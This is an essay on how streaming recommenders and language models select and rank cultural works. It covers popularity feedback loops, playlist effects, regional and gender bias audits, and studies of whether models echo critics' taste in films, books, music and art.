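Golding's typescript had to get past a publisher's reader before anyone could buy the book. A musician can now put a song on the major streaming services without persuading an editor first, so most of the selection happens after publication. The services carried 184 million tracks in 2023, and nearly 80 million of them drew fewer than ten streams, according to the *Study on the discoverability of diverse European cultural content* (Clarke, Vroonhof et al., 2026), written for the European Commission. The musicians behind those tracks had no rejection to dispute, because no editor had turned them down.

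### From the catalogue to the screen

Most recommender systems work in stages, and people make choices at each stage. In *Visibility Allocation Systems*, Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues (2025) reduce much of this process to two basic operations, filtering, which keeps the items that pass some test, and sorting, which orders items by some value.

The system filters songs before scoring them, because scoring 184 million tracks for every visitor would take too long. A quick search cuts the catalogue to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, and the system never scores the rest, even songs the listener would have liked. The search may look for songs whose numerical descriptions are close to the listener's, or songs that often share playlists with ones the listener has saved. The company's staff decide where candidates may come from and which songs are eligible, given licences, age limits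 and rules against spam.

Some of the tests depend on musical judgment. *Nearest but Not Dearest* (2026) describes a system that finds songs resembling a starting song from their content, without using listening records. Songs that resemble each other can still fit badly together, as when a nursery rhyme follows a quiet folk song, so the system has a list of mismatch labels that includes "wrong language", "devotional" and "children's". A label applies only when a song clashes with the starting song, so a hymn may follow another hymn. Four of the company's professional curators took part in the evaluation. The paper also warns that uneven use of the labels could disadvantage less dominant languages and traditions.

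A slower and more accurate model then scores the remaining candidates by predicting what the listener will do with each. Suppose it predicts a 70 per cent chance that the listener will finish song A and a 2 per cent chance that she will save it, against 55 and 10 per cent for song B. If the company counts only finished plays, A ranks first. If a finish counts for one point and a save for three, B ranks first, with 0.85 points to A's 0.76. With the same predictions, the order depends on how much the company values a save, which listening data alone cannot settle. This choice is the nearest thing a recommender has to an editorial policy. It also gives the company some power to shape what musicians make, since a service that rewards finished plays gives them a reason to write shorter songs.

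The company then applies rules to adjust the sorted list. Typical rules stop one artist from filling the screen, leave out songs the listener has just heard, or keep explicit lyrics off a child's account. Other rules serve the business. In Spotify's Discovery Mode, for example, labels accept a lower royalty on some plays in return for a better chance of being recommended.

Nobody has played a new song yet, so the company has to decide how many listeners to try it on. Engineers call these trials exploration. One method ranks songs by an optimistic estimate of the share of listeners who will finish them. If 4 of the first 10 listeners finished a new song, the true rate could easily be 15 points above or below 40 per cent. An older song that 4,500 of 10,000 listeners finished is almost certainly within a point of 45. Adding the likely error to each estimate puts the new song at about 55 per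 cent and the old one below 46, so the new song gets the next play. If listeners keep abandoning it, the estimate falls, the likely error shrinks, and the song drops down the list. Exploration gives some people songs they dislike, so a company that wants good figures this month has a reason to do less of it.

Finally, the listener responds, and engineers use the responses to train the next version of the model. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) describes the result as a loop in which exposure changes behaviour, behaviour changes the data, and the new data change later exposure. The data have a large gap, because a service records how people reacted to the songs it offered but has little evidence about how they would have reacted to the others.

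### When plays lead to more plays

The loop can turn one of two equally good songs into a hit and leave the other with almost nothing. Suppose songs A and B start with one play each, and every new play goes to one of them at random, in proportion to the plays it already has. Each song has an even chance of getting the first new play. If A gets it, A has two of the three plays, and so a two-thirds chance of getting the next. The chance that A gets both of the first two new plays is 1/2 × 2/3, or one in three. B has the same chance of getting both, and the remaining one in three is the chance that each song gets one.

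All possible play counts for A remain equally likely however long the process runs. After n new plays, any particular order in which A received k of them has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, where k! means 1 × 2 × ... × k. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, and multiplying the two expressions gives the probability that A received exactly k plays, which is 1/(n + 1) for every k from 0 to n. After 1,000 new plays, for example, A is as likely to have received 3 of them as 500.

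In the long run, A's share of plays is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 100 per cent. It ends above 75 per cent a quarter of the time, and so does B's, so half the time one of two identical songs takes more than three quarters of the plays. Whichever song gets the first new play finishes ahead three times out of four.

Suppose a streaming service has two songs with one play each and always promotes the one with more plays. Chance decides which song gets the next play, and that song then gets every play after it. After 100 new plays, it has 101 of the 102 total. This would happen even if the other song were better, because nobody would hear that song again and the service would have no data to correct the mistake. Reserving one play in ten for a song picked at random would give the less-played song one play in twenty. If the service also ranked songs by the proportion of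 listeners who finished them instead of by total plays, those few plays would eventually show which song was better.

### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

Real listeners have their own tastes, search for songs by name and get bored, so no actual market follows either rule exactly. It is also impossible to rerun a hit's career to see whether it would succeed again. To address this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a small music market, often known as Music Lab, and ran several copies of it side by side, as reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*.

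The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars, and download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. Downloads by people who saw no counts measured each song's quality, in the limited sense of how much it appealed to these participants.

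In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and the ranked column increased the inequality. Success was also harder to predict, since a song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. These differences grew in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

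Salganik and colleagues suggest that even competent experts fail to predict hits because people influence each other's choices. That would explain why publishers and record companies guess wrong so often, and it would make the overproduction Hirsch described a sensible response to this unpredictability.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up study, tested whether false popularity could become real. Researchers reversed the songs' true order of popularity and let 12,207 participants choose. Most songs that looked popular became popular. The reversal did not last across the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs regained their popularity.

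Both experiments were very different from a streaming service. Participants could take part only once, could not share opinions, and had few songs to choose from. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger outside the laboratory, where marketing and reviews add to it. The ranked column is the closer comparison for recommender systems, but it both showed people which songs were popular and put those songs where they would look first. A personalised list often puts songs where people will look first without showing how popular they are, and the experiment did not measure how much of the effect would remain in that case.

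### What the ranking adds

Personalisation could in principle reduce the advantage of popular works by finding the few hundred people who would love an obscure song. Researchers say a ranking has popularity bias when it favours already popular items more than users' preferences warrant. The definition refers to preferences because a song that most people like should appear in most people's lists. In the example of the two equally good songs, a service that gives one of them three quarters of the plays has a popularity bias, even though the listeners have no complaint about what they hear.

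*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports on a model from the streaming service Deezer, applied to a large collection of Spotify playlists. Songs that were common in the training data took an even larger share of the recommendations, while many rare songs received none. The recommendations had a Gini coefficient of 0.87, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one item gets everything. According to figures cited in the same work, radio has been more unequal, with the top 1 per cent of new songs receiving 99.99 per cent of plays, so a biased recommender may still be an improvement on the gatekeepers it replaced.

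In book recommendation, the choice of model matters as much as the data. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Kalra and Daniil (2025) tested eleven methods, including two simple baselines, on 70,622 ratings from a book-sharing website. The methods recommended popular books even to "long-tail" readers, for whom popular titles made up less than 30 per cent of the books they had rated. Specialists, who had read about three themes on average, got suggestions covering nearly seven, while those who had read about ten got seven, so people with very different habits received rather similar lists.

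In a test of book recommendation methods, the most accurate method recommended 91 per cent of the available books at least once, while several others recommended less than 15 per cent. A company that chooses a narrower method therefore cannot defend it by saying that good predictions require a narrow selection. Despite its wide coverage, the most accurate method still overrepresented popular themes. The test used old ratings and simulated lists, so it did not show whether readers using a live service would follow the suggestions.

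### Editors with dashboards

Streaming services left some of these decisions to people. They began hiring people to compile playlists in about 2014, and by 2017 Spotify employed roughly 150 of them. Many had been radio presenters or music journalists. Editors compiled some playlists, software compiled others for each listener, and a third kind combined the two. Although services called some playlists "handcrafted", *Playlists and the datafication of music formatting* argues that the contrast between human and machine does not hold in practice.

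In a song's first week, editors often decided which playlists to put it on and how high. After that they watched the skips, saves and finished plays, and moved down or removed songs that listeners abandoned. One curator at Google Play Music estimated that his choices were 10 per cent personal taste, 40 per cent editorial and 50 per cent algorithmic. Spotify's Discover Weekly, a personal list of suggestions, drew partly on programs that scanned music blogs and reviews.

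Promoters learned to use this system. One ran a competition in which fans had to count how often a singer used a certain word in a song, which meant playing it over and over. He said the extra plays got the song into other people's personal lists the following week.

Playlist curators choose songs they expect to do well anyway, which makes it hard to measure how many streams a playlist adds. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2020), in *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, looked for sudden changes in a song's daily streams when a big playlist added or dropped it. They estimated that a place on Today's Top Hits, which Spotify's editors compiled and 18.5 million people followed, brought a song almost 20 million extra streams, nearly a quarter of the average total for songs on the list.

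The Global Top 50 is an automatic chart of the previous day's streams with 11.5 million followers. A comparison of songs that just made the chart with songs that just missed it found a gain of about 3 million streams, or 3.3 per cent. The editors' list had fewer than twice as many followers but more than six times the effect. First place on the American New Music Friday, a weekly list of 50 new songs, added about 14 million streams.

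Spotify owned the 25 most-followed playlists. It had a commercial reason to favour independent songs on them if, as people in the industry widely believed, it paid independent labels less per play than the three major record companies that had long dominated sales. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen (2024), in *Platform Power Struggle*, followed 519,810 songs that entered new-music playlists between 2017 and 2020. The number of places on those playlists roughly doubled, from 115,000 to 237,000. Spotify used the extra places to test more independent songs, and the independent share of new-music promotion rose from 38 to 55 per cent.

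This exploration gave exposure to music that radio had mostly excluded. Spotify's own playlists also promoted independent songs more than their later success justified, at least compared with playlists run by the major labels. Spotify may have wanted to widen access or to reduce its royalty payments, and the same playlists would have served both purposes.

Luis Aguiar, Joel Waldfogel and Sarah B. Waldfogel examined how curators ranked songs on New Music Friday in 2017. If women's songs later did better than men's songs of the same rank, that would mean curators had ranked women too low. The evidence instead suggested that curators favoured independent labels and, less clearly, women. But the test uses later success as its standard. If listeners or radio stations are prejudiced against women, women's songs will earn fewer streams, and a curator who ranks them fairly will appear to favour them.

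### Audits from outside

All those figures are at least six years old, and they mostly concern playlists that everyone could see. More recent audits have examined automated recommendations. For the European Commission's study, researchers gave a popular streaming service's official recommendation tool lists of songs and recorded what it suggested. If a list contained no local artists, the share of local songs in the suggestions stayed close to zero in every country, according to Side-Line's *Is Europe’s music being erased on streaming platforms like Spotify?*, which describes the full report. Adding local songs to the list brought more local suggestions, but not always in proportion. In some small countries that share a language with a larger market, the share of local songs in the suggestions remained well below their share of the list.

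Someone who already plays local bands will therefore hear of others, while someone who does not may never learn of any. The tool is only one part of a streaming service, though, and a short list of songs is a poor substitute for years of listening. Clarke and colleagues found that European music did better in the top streaming charts, where it made up 38 per cent of songs. Domestic artists accounted for 24 points of that and artists from other EU countries for only 14.

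University of Melbourne's *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?* describes an analysis of more than 2 million tracks that compared AI-generated playlists with those made by editors. The AI-generated playlists in the sample used a quarter as many different tracks and were less likely to include regional music. In every country studied, the composition of the AI-generated playlists closely resembled that of the American lists.

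User numbers help explain why Australians get American lists. Limelight, an Australian arts magazine, reports that Spotify had 115 million active users in North America and 12.5 million in Australia, so Australians' choices have comparatively little weight in the algorithm. This looks like popularity bias because Australians prefer local music, and a service that gave them what they wanted would not produce American lists.

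Figures for total listening are harder to interpret. The Point (2025) reports that Australia Institute research found a decline in Australian artists' presence among the 10,000 most streamed in the country between 2021 and 2024. In New Zealand, local music made up 3.8 per cent of streams in the 2025 financial year, down about a third since 2021, according to Massey University's *Spotify Wrapped ghosted NZ music again. Local artists and audiences deserve more*. Recommenders could have caused these declines, but so could changes in taste or in record companies' spending on local acts.

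Small markets also fare differently from one another. The consultancy Music Tomorrow found in *Algorithmic Discoverability and Cultural Fairness on Music Streaming Platforms* that recommendations gave French-language artists fairly strong support in France but not in Canada. Human decisions add to the difference. Charles University's *Czechia on the Streaming Periphery* summarises interviews with Czech artists, distributors and record-company staff, which indicate that Spotify ranks countries by priority and divides its attention accordingly. Both its editors and its algorithms tended to favour Anglo-American music.

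The clearest result on gender comes from a test of a widely used algorithm outside any particular service. Researchers reported in The Conversation in 2021 that the algorithm was more likely to pick music by men than by women, and they proposed changing the ranking to give women more exposure. Clarke and colleagues conclude that gender imbalances in music persist despite some improvement, and that editors can do much to help women and independent artists. Together with the New Music Friday results, this suggests that women do better where people intervene, although nobody has compared editors and software on the same songs. Audiences are unlikely to press for change, since *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025) found limited awareness of such disparities among the Italian listeners it studied.

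The evidence on video concerns viewers more than creators. *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (2026) used automated accounts with male or female profiles and found that YouTube showed the two groups different political topics and viewpoints. A simple model that recommends whatever similar users have watched reproduced the difference, so it could have arisen without anyone at YouTube intending it. The audit does not show whether women who make videos reach fewer people.

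Recommenders control less of the market for books, because physical shops still make about 75 per cent of European sales. On the platforms with a global audience that Clarke and colleagues examined, EU titles typically made up less than 10 per cent of the most popular books. Domestic titles did much better on local platforms. However, these popularity lists are based on what readers bought or rated, and the shortage of translations would keep many European books off them even if the platforms ranked books fairly.

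### Private lists and public verdicts

Recommender systems clearly select works, and they also shape some works through what they reward. It is harder for them to consecrate works, because that requires a visible dividing line between works that is the same for everyone and that others treat as settled.

A personal playlist meets none of these conditions. Only one listener normally sees it, it soon changes, and it may put a revered song next to one with forty plays. The Paris dealers Accominotti studied raised the value of their chosen painters by keeping them apart from the rest, which is hardly possible when millions of playlists mix revered and obscure songs. Musicians also gain little by announcing that they appeared in a stranger's weekly mix, whereas novelists can advertise a prize on a book's cover.

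The lists may be less individual than they look. If automated playlists draw on a small pool of songs and resemble each other across countries, as in the Australian audit, then the software has divided the catalogue into selected works and the rest, much as an academy would. But the public cannot see this division, so people cannot honour it. Private recommendations do show up publicly, in stream counts and sold-out concerts for example, and later selectors may rely on those, as they may have relied on the early reception of American films. A recommender does not consecrate works itself, but it can affect which ones others consecrate by deciding who gets early attention.

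Charts are a stronger case for consecration. Spotify's Global Top 50 is public, the same for everyone, and limited to a fixed number of places, like the Académie française. But consecration is supposed to last and to recognize more than popularity, while Spotify recalculates the chart every day and ranks songs only by popularity. "Trending" lists and bestseller badges also fall short. A song may trend for only an afternoon, and an online shop with thousands of narrow categories can rank thousands of products first.

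People can still treat such lists as judgements of merit. Spotify Wrapped, the company's annual summary of listening, includes national rankings, and the Massey University article complains that New Zealand's musicians barely appear in them. James English would recognise this complaint, since it assumes that a place in the rankings is worth having. But the article calls for more listeners and more support for local music, rather than recognition of it as great art.

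Flagship playlists come closest to conferring honour, because somebody has chosen the songs and outsiders have acted on the choice. In the late 2010s, radio programmers asked promoters about a song's Spotify numbers and whether the streaming services had taken it up. But they seem to have wanted this information for a commercial forecast of whether the song would hold an audience. A human editor also helped choose the songs, so any honour that came with a place on Today's Top Hits did not come from software alone.

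Researchers could build on Aguiar and Waldfogel's comparison of songs just inside and just outside the Global Top 50 to test whether public lists raise a song's standing as well as its audience. They could follow the songs in 50th and 51st place for several years and count their prizes, places on critics' lists and festival invitations, adjusting for the extra streams that the chart brings. If the songs in 50th place still did better, the chart would be raising their standing. This test would not work on personal playlists, because they have no public ranking for a jury to see.

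## Do language models repeat the judgments of critics?

Recommender systems learn mostly from what people played, bought or finished, while language models learn from what people wrote, and much of what people write about art is judgment. When a user asks which of two films is better, the model's answer draws on decades of those judgments. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, found that the answer usually matches critical acclaim rather than box office success, but that the ranking changes a good deal when the user asks for a recommendation instead.

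### How a verdict gets into a model

A language model picks up verdicts on films while it learns to predict text. If most sentences in its training data that begin "*The Rules of the Game* is one of the" continue with "greatest films ever made", the model becomes more likely to produce that continuation. Critics state their verdicts outright in reviews, and teachers imply theirs by putting films they think worth students' time on a university syllabus. Lists of great films group each title with others that people admire. Jee and Shaw consider texts of this kind the likely source of the pattern they found, though they did not examine any training data.

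Later training on people's ratings can add other preferences. If the raters like answers that praise Jean Renoir, or just answers that sound well read, the model will produce more of them. Jee and Shaw leave open how much this stage contributes.

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that rates the visual appeal of images, suggests how much the choice of raters can matter. Its scores determined which pictures were used to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced most of the human ratings behind the program to English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. Their tests of the program included 81,444 pictures from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. The program gave at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality in this research, to 208 of 214 works by Edouard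 Cortès, a painter of Paris street scenes, but to only one of Picasso's 762 works and none of Andy Warhol's 107. Few curators would agree with these scores, and a model trained on critics' prose would probably rank these painters quite differently.

### Much discussed or well spoken of

How often people discuss a work and how well they speak of it can affect a model's judgment in opposite ways. A superhero film may attract a vast amount of indifferent comment, while a Bengali film from 1955 attracts a little, nearly all of it admiring. A model that mainly reflected the tone of discussion would favour the Bengali film, while one that mainly reflected its volume would favour the superhero film, much like the popularity bias in recommender systems.

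Jee and Shaw tested these two predictions against each other with 200 films in three groups. Eighty were acclaimed films, which appeared on a list that combines decades of critics' polls but not on a list of the highest-grossing films of all time. Another eighty were hits, which appeared only on the box-office list. The remaining 40, including *The Godfather*, were on both. Users of the film website IMDb had cast a median of 26,432 votes per acclaimed film and 312,582 per hit, so the hits were far more visible.

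Eight models were tested: a smaller and a larger one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Alibaba. Each received pairs of film titles, with the year of release, and the question "Which of these two films do you prefer?" It had to answer A or B, because models often hedge when they can. ("Prefer" here describes a pattern in the answers and does not imply that a model likes anything.) Each model made 20,000 choices, or 160,000 in all.

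### From choices to a ranking

Two hundred films make 19,900 possible pairs, and each run of the experiment had only 4,000 questions, so most pairs never came up in a given run. To rank all the films, Jee and Shaw used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that estimates competitors' strengths from the results of their contests. Each film gets a positive number as its strength, and its chance of beating another film is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. A film of strength 3 beats a film of strength 1 with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent. A film of strength 9 beats the film of strength 3 with the same probability, 9/(9 + 3), and beats the film of strength 1 90 per cent of the time. The formula gives that last figure even if those two films were never compared.

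Software finds the strengths by correcting them repeatedly. In each round, it takes each of a film's opponents and divides the number of times the two films met by their combined strength. It adds up the results, then divides the film's total wins by that sum to get its new strength. Suppose two films met four times and the first won three. If both start at 1, the first moves to 3 ÷ (4/2), or 1.5, and the second to 1 ÷ (4/2), or 0.5. The ratio of their strengths is now three to one, which matches the results, and another round changes nothing.

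The method assumes that one scale underlies all the choices. That assumption would make little sense if a model often picked film X over Y, Y over Z, and then Z over X. Random choices would produce such cycles in 25 per cent of triples. The models produced them in 3.8 to 12.7 per cent, so a single ranking describes their answers reasonably well.

In every model, the acclaimed films won most of their matchups against the hits. Jee and Shaw call this critical acclaim orientation, the tendency of language models to prefer works praised by critics to works that only sold well.

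| Developer | Acclaimed films beat hits, smaller model | Acclaimed films beat hits, larger model | Films on both lists beat hits, smaller model | Films on both lists beat hits, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 70.3% | 87.8% | 89.5% | 90.2% |
| Anthropic | 65.6% | 77.7% | 79.9% | 91.4% |
| Mistral | 77.1% | 84.1% | 89.7% | 89.0% |
| Alibaba | 66.3% | 79.7% | 76.6% | 85.2% |

The orientation was stronger in the larger model of each family. Small models may have learned too little about obscure films to favour them. If so, the acclaimed films should do better in larger models, while the famous films on both lists, which every model has learned about, should do about the same. The OpenAI and Mistral results fit this explanation. In the Anthropic and Alibaba families, however, the famous films also did better in the larger models, so something else must also change as models grow,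 and the experiment cannot identify it.

*Spirited Away*, *The Godfather*, *Portrait of a Lady on Fire*, *Pather Panchali* and *Yojimbo* ranked highest across the eight models. *The Angry Birds Movie* and *Cars 2* were near the bottom. The Brazilian documentary *Twenty Years Later* was also near the bottom, although critics rate it highly. Its Portuguese title has a different meaning, and the models may not have connected the English title with what critics had written about the film.

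### Critics' taste or everybody's

IMDb users also rated the acclaimed films higher, giving them a median of 7.81 out of 10 and the hits 6.98, so these figures don't show critics' tastes prevailing over the public's. People who seek out a film like *Pather Panchali* probably expect to enjoy it, which raises its rating. Jee and Shaw therefore used regression to estimate how the groups would differ if the films were alike in other respects. The estimated differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely the films' strengths were spread.

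Before any adjustment, their estimates put the acclaimed films 0.97 ahead of the hits. Among films of the same era with the same number of IMDb votes, the lead grows to 1.44, because the acclaimed films are less well known and this had reduced their lead. When user ratings are also equal, the lead shrinks to 0.70. About half of the lead at equal visibility is therefore associated with a judgment that ordinary viewers share, and the rest with critical acclaim or something else that critics' favourites have in common.

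The adjusted figures also put the acclaimed films 0.55 ahead of the films on both lists, which could mean that commercial success counts against an acclaimed film. Bourdieu might have predicted this, since he thought mass-market success usually lowers artists' standing among their peers. Jee and Shaw offer that reading cautiously. Commercial success may add nothing once critics have approved, or thin coverage may have hidden the models' regard for obscure films until the adjustment revealed it. Forced choices also cannot separate attraction from aversion. A model may pick a little-known classic mainly because its training text contained many scathing reviews of the alternative.

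### Preferring and recommending

The main limit on these findings is that changing the question can change the ranking. Jee and Shaw also asked the four larger models which film they would recommend to a general audience. They compared rankings using a correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. Asking which film the model "preferred", which it "liked more" and which was "closer to its taste" gave rankings that correlated with one another at about 0.85. The general-audience ranking correlated with these at only 0.26 to 0.31. The training text evidently contains information about what crowds enjoy as well as what critics admire, and the wording of the question affects which of the two the ranking reflects.

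Someone who asks for a film to suit the whole family may therefore never see the critics' ranking. Many requests are less clear. "What's worth seeing from the 1960s?" could be a request for great films or enjoyable ones, and the model has to infer which from context.

The experiment also named both films for the model, whereas real users often name none. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, studied which restaurants AI assistants recommend. He counted 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali and put 96 tourists' questions to four assistants, repeatedly, over seven days. At least 85.6 per cent of the venues never came up. Venues with many reviews or their own website were more likely to appear. A better star rating made no detectable difference to whether a venue appeared, and only helped decide which of the recommended venues came first. The company that carried out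 and paid for the study disclosed a commercial interest in the subject. If films work the same way, a model will favour an obscure masterpiece over a blockbuster whenever a user names both, but will seldom mention it otherwise.

Jee and Shaw list other limits. They tested one art form, asked every question in English, and gave the models only titles and dates. Their critics' list also leans towards the film traditions of western Europe and North America.

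### What models pick out of a pile

Audits of models as curators have often used material that no critic has reviewed, so the models had no critics' judgments of it to repeat. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google batches of 100 social media posts and asked each for a top ten, repeating this 5,400 times with six different instructions. The models favoured divisive posts under almost all of the instructions. "Rank these posts", which gave no criteria, produced the second-strongest preference for divisive posts, after a request for posts that would start a debate. A company that gives its model no criteria is still making an editorial choice, because the model's defaults then determine the ranking.

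A later experiment, *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), examined whose posts the models chose, using 10,000 posts by 1,000 people who had reported their age, race, income and other traits in a survey. Even when the models saw only the text, they over-represented authors aged 65 and over by 3.5 percentage points and under-represented Black authors by 1.6 to 2.7 points, depending on the model.

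Part of the age gap arose because the models favoured posts about news and social issues, which made up 48.7 per cent of posts by the oldest authors and 15.3 per cent of those by the youngest. Adding likes and follower counts generally widened the gaps between groups, while identifying the authors changed little. Hiding authors' names would therefore not have made the selection balanced. A preference for serious subjects, which many critics share, could have a similar effect on novelists.

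Academic papers, like novels, carry the marks of earlier gatekeepers, such as the name of a journal. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, gave eight models ten computer science papers at a time and asked for the best match to a query. They then swapped the labels of prestigious and obscure papers without changing the titles or abstracts. The recommendation changed 39.2 per cent of the time overall, and 22 to 27 per cent of the time in the three most advanced models. In a pilot with three small models, where a paper was published influenced the recommendation more than its authors' records, its number of citations or its university did.

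Not all of these changes favoured prestige. When the researchers gave a middling paper impressive credentials instead, the models chose it 27.1 per cent of the time, against 25.6 per cent expected by chance. Labels clearly affect the models' choices, but an impressive label does not reliably get a paper chosen.

Telling the models to ignore prestige helped less than it would appear from their explanations alone. A strongly worded instruction cut the share of explanations that mentioned prestige from 31.6 to 7.6 per cent, but the share of recommendations that changed with the labels fell only from 44.2 to 31.4 per cent.

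Models that assess papers show a similar weakness. *Prestige over merit* (2025) reports that models judged identical manuscripts more harshly when they were attributed to less prestigious institutions. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the journal's prestige outweighed the institution's. For a novel, the nearest equivalents are the publisher's name and the words "winner of the Booker Prize", and an experiment could swap those just as easily.

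### Books, music and pictures

A model may also recognise a famous book without any label. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) gave DeepSeek R1 thirty passages, ranging from the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* to anonymous forum posts, and read the reasoning it wrote before scoring them. It named the author or the work for six passages, all celebrated. The four literary passages it named averaged 9.5 out of 10, while the one literary passage it did not name, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, got 8.

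Six passages cannot establish much, and Moëll calls the evidence suggestive. The model also responded to the writing itself. Scores for famous passages fell by 5.6 points when he made changes such as flattening their rhythm and removing their imagery and distinctive voice. An author's reputation can influence human readers too. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) cites research in which people found a metaphor more meaningful if they believed that a famous poet rather than a computer program had written it.

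Popularity seems to matter more when models recommend books than when they judge them. In *τ-Rec-Books* (2026), a test of AI agents that help users find books, searching by category concentrated attention on the most popular titles. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) also reports popularity bias in models used as recommenders. This fits the gap between the films models prefer and the films they recommend. However, the catalogue in *τ-Rec-Books* had no literary fiction, which excluded many of the critics' favourites.

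The evidence on music is more about how models treat different countries than about whether they repeat critics' judgments. In *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, Kruspe (2025) asked ChatGPT-4 and the French model Mixtral for "Top 100" lists in categories including singers, bands and composers. Americans and other Western musicians dominated the lists, and musicians from Asia and Africa were almost absent. Asking in Spanish or Chinese made little difference. When she had the models rate each country's music, countries such as India scored well mainly on "tradition".

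Those models are now old, but later work on other subjects suggests that making models larger will not by itself solve the problem. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) collected 1.9 billion data points on how models treat politicians, countries, companies and other named entities. Larger models had stronger biases, including a preference for western countries that persisted when prompts were in Chinese or Russian. Training models to follow instructions reduced bias. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that the language of a question does change the cultural background a model draws on, so switching languages may alter the references in an answer more than the ranking.

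Few studies have directly tested works in smaller languages. In the film experiment, only 12 of the 80 acclaimed films were in English, yet the acclaimed films as a group beat a set of mostly English-language hits. This suggests that a foreign-language film can do very well, provided that critics whose work circulates in English have praised it. *Pather Panchali* has had such admirers since the 1950s. A Bengali film that only Bengali critics admire would have had little chance of being included in the experiment.

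In visual art, the picture-scoring program had a western slant. Taylor and colleagues ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and no African, Oceanian, Egyptian or Islamic work reached 6.5. But Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score of any department, which a simple bias toward the western canon would not explain. The program seems to give higher scores to flat, realistic pictures, and photographs of ancient pots and statues score low by that standard.

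Other tests on images give mixed results on whether models repeat the art world's old prejudices. *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models often fit non-western objects into the chronology of European art. But *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (2026) compared two models' scores for 743 works at the Metropolitan by known artists and found no significant gap between works by men and works by women.

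### Borrowed authority

To consecrate a film, a model would have to draw a visible line between great films and the rest, draw it in the same place for everyone, and have other people treat it as settled. Models come closest to meeting the second condition. Repeated runs of the film experiment gave much the same rankings, and all eight models leaned the same way. Millions of people who ask separately could therefore get similar opinions, although a chatbot's answers may vary with a user's history.

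Anyone can ask a chatbot for the ten greatest films, but the answer is private, so the user doesn't know whether others got the same ten. There is also no good evidence that anyone treats such answers as settled. Jee and Shaw measured what models chose, but did not track what juries, editors or teachers did afterwards.

A model that calls *Pather Panchali* a masterpiece is repeating a judgment that critics made, but the user may credit it to the model. In *Computational Hermeneutics* (2026), Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues object that chat interfaces often present a model as having a "god's eye point of view", when every interpretation of a work comes from a particular time and place. Unlike a signed review, which names the critic, a chatbot's answer may blend thousands of opinions without attributing any of them.

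An institution can act as a gatekeeper even when it borrows its judgments from others. Examination boards did not discover *Lord of the Flies*, but they helped to make it a classic by setting it, which meant that pupils had to read it. Language models could have a similar effect if teachers built syllabuses from chatbots' lists, or if festival programmers used those lists to choose revivals.

The best evidence that models have an authority of their own would come from works that they and critics rank differently. Critics rank *Twenty Years Later* highly, for example, but the models rank it near the bottom. If such films began to disappear from syllabuses and festivals while equally acclaimed films that models rank highly stayed, the models would be exercising their own authority. Without such evidence, it is more accurate to say that models help to maintain reputations than that they consecrate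 works.

### If critics write less

Maintaining reputations becomes a problem when opinion ought to change. Baumann found that critics wrote about twenty old films far more seriously after 1960 than on release. A language model trained on the reviews available in 1950 would have been unlikely to discuss *Casablanca* as art. For opinion to change, critics had to reconsider old films and somebody had to publish what they wrote.

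American newspapers now publish much less book criticism than they used to. A first novel may come out with publicity and readers' ratings but hardly any considered reviews. A model would then have plenty of critical writing about Virginia Woolf but almost none about the new novelist. Research papers may face a related difficulty. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found that models asked for important work in a field tended to favour papers that developed existing ideas over disruptive ones.

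Text written by models could also make old verdicts harder to change. Suppose that critics have written 100 pieces about a novel, 90 of them admiring, and that ten critics then each publish a hostile reassessment. The share of admiring pieces falls from 90 to about 82 per cent. If models had already added 900 pieces in the same proportions, the ten reassessments would lower it only to about 89 per cent. This assumes that every text counts equally in training. Developers can change that by removing near-copies or giving more weight to recent criticism.

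Models that search the web can read a review the day it comes out, without being retrained. However, their information may still be out of date. The assistants in Pitenin's study all searched the web and still recommended permanently closed venues 93 times. Searching also doesn't help when no reviews exist.

Readers and viewers could fill part of the gap. In the film experiment, IMDb ratings predicted the models' choices better than the number of votes did, so new works might build a reputation from audience ratings alone. Models could then apply critics' standards to older works and audiences' standards to newer ones. That would suit a new film with many enthusiastic viewers, but a slow film with a small audience, the kind critics used to rescue, would have much less written in its favour.

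## Can AI judge new work that has no reputation?

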